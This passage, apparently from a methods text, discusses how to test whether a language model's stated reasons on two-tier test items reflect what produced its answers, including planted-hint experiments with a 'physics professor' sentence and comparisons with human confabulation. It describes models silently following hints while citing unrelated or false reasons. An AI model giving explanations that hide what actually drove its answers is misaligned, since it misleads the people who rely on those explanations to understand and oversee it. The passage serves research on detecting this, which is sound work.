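On the item about the hollowed-out object, the answer "sink" doesn't fit the reason "the density decreases". This mismatch is evidence that the stated reason did not produce the answer, because correct reasoning from falling density would not lead to "sink". The evidence isn't conclusive, since the model may have reasoned that the object would rise and then picked the wrong letter, or it may have the rule backwards. In the television question, the working clearly influenced the choice, even though it ended at 6% and the answer was 4.67%.

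The answer "stay suspended" and the reason "the hollow has no effect" are both wrong, but they fit each other. A teacher would say that a student who chose them has a misconception that led to the answer. A model may have done the same, or it may have answered first and then picked the only reason that fits. Asking the reason tier alone, in a fresh conversation, helps to separate these possibilities. If the model still says that the hollow has no effect, it apparently makes this mistake whether or not it has an answer to justify, which makes it more likely that the mistake led to the answer. If it picks the correct reason instead, it probably chose the wrong one earlier to fit its answer.

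A correct answer paired with a matching correct reason, such as "float" with "the density decreases", gives the weakest evidence of what produced the answer. A model that knows physics will tend to pick the correct reason because it is true, whereas the best available explanation for picking a wrong reason is often its link to the answer. The correct pair does show that the model can select the correct statement and that its two choices fit together, which may be all a teacher needs from a student. But it cannot show that the statement led to the answer. Repeating the item 61 times with the same result doesn't help, because a model that justifies a remembered answer can do so just as reliably.

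The order in which the answer and the reason are written limits what any of these pairs can show. A reason requested after an unexplained answer cannot have influenced that answer. It may still be faithful if whatever led to the answer also shapes the explanation, but *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) notes that nothing in the arrangement guarantees this. Working written before the answer could have influenced it, so *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) conjectured that such working would reveal more about the model's decision. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) points out that this order does not guarantee faithfulness either, and the hint experiments confirm this.

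A researcher can test working that comes before the answer by cutting it, corrupting it or moving it to another version of the question. If the answer changes, the working mattered. Editing a reason that follows the answer cannot change the answer, so the researcher can only change the question and see whether the answer and the reason change together. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) applies this kind of test to questions about images. In one version, which closely resembles a two-tier item with a written reason, the model answers first and then explains why, naming only the objects that were relevant to its decision. In another version, it explains first.

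### A two-tier item with a planted hint

A hint experiment can be built into an ordinary two-tier item. Here the hint appears before the first answer, unlike the inserted answers in the earlier experiment on commitment. The hollowed-out object would need four versions of the answer tier, each run 60 times in fresh conversations:

1. The question as it stands.
2. The question with the sentence "A physics professor thinks the object will sink."
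3. The question with the sentence "A physics professor thinks the object will float."
4. The question with the sentence "A physics professor wrote this question."

The fourth version checks whether merely mentioning a professor changes the answers. The reason tier then follows as usual, except that the researcher should add a sixth option, "I relied on someone else's answer", and ask for a short written explanation. None of the original five reasons mentions another person's opinion, so none of them fits a model that followed the professor. The sixth option has to appear in every version, because some models may choose it even when nobody has suggested an answer.

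Suppose the model answers "sink" in 6 of 60 runs without a hint and in 36 of 60 with a hint that the professor favours sinking. The hint then accounts for about 30 of the 36 answers. If the model acknowledges the professor in only nine of those 36 answer-reason pairs, it left the hint out in at least 21 of the 30 cases the hint influenced. If the reason it chose instead was mostly "the object's volume decreases", it was using false physics to support an answer that came from the hint.

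The third version is more revealing for a two-tier test. Suppose the model answers "float" in 30 runs without a hint and in 54 when the professor favours floating, each time giving falling density as its reason. All 54 pairs of answer and reason are coherent and earn full credit, but about 24 of the answers would have been different without the professor's hint. No scoring rule could pick out those 24, because they look the same as the rest.

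Even when a model acknowledges the hint, it may not be reporting what produced its answer. The professor's sentence is still in the context when the model gives its reason, so the model could infer, as any reader might, that the sentence probably mattered. To check for this, the researcher can take an item that the model gets right every time and add a hint that agrees with the correct answer. The hint can hardly change the answer there, so a model that often credits the professor is probably guessing at its own reasons.

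### People misreport their reasons too

Psychologists raised the same suspicion about people long before language models existed. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson described a study in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None gave its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have affected them. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their choices by working out what would plausibly have caused them, much as an onlooker would.

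People also defend wrong answers and fail to apply rules they can state. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave people and 46 language models short problems about everyday events. In one, a pot of soup is on the table when someone turns on the stove, and the question is whether the soup gets warmer or colder. Both groups often got this wrong but did well when the soup was on the stove. When 70 people later saw problems they had answered incorrectly, they tended to repeat their mistakes and even justified them. Studdiford and Lupyan also cite earlier work in which people who could explain the difference between odd and even numbers often mistook 798 for an odd number.

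A student's correct reason, like a model's, does not prove what produced the answer. This is usually not a problem for teachers, who want to know which ideas a student holds and can ask a different question the next week. The cause of an answer is in one respect easier to study in a model. A student who has seen an item once will remember it, but a researcher can give a model the same item hundreds of times in fresh conversations, changing only one sentence.
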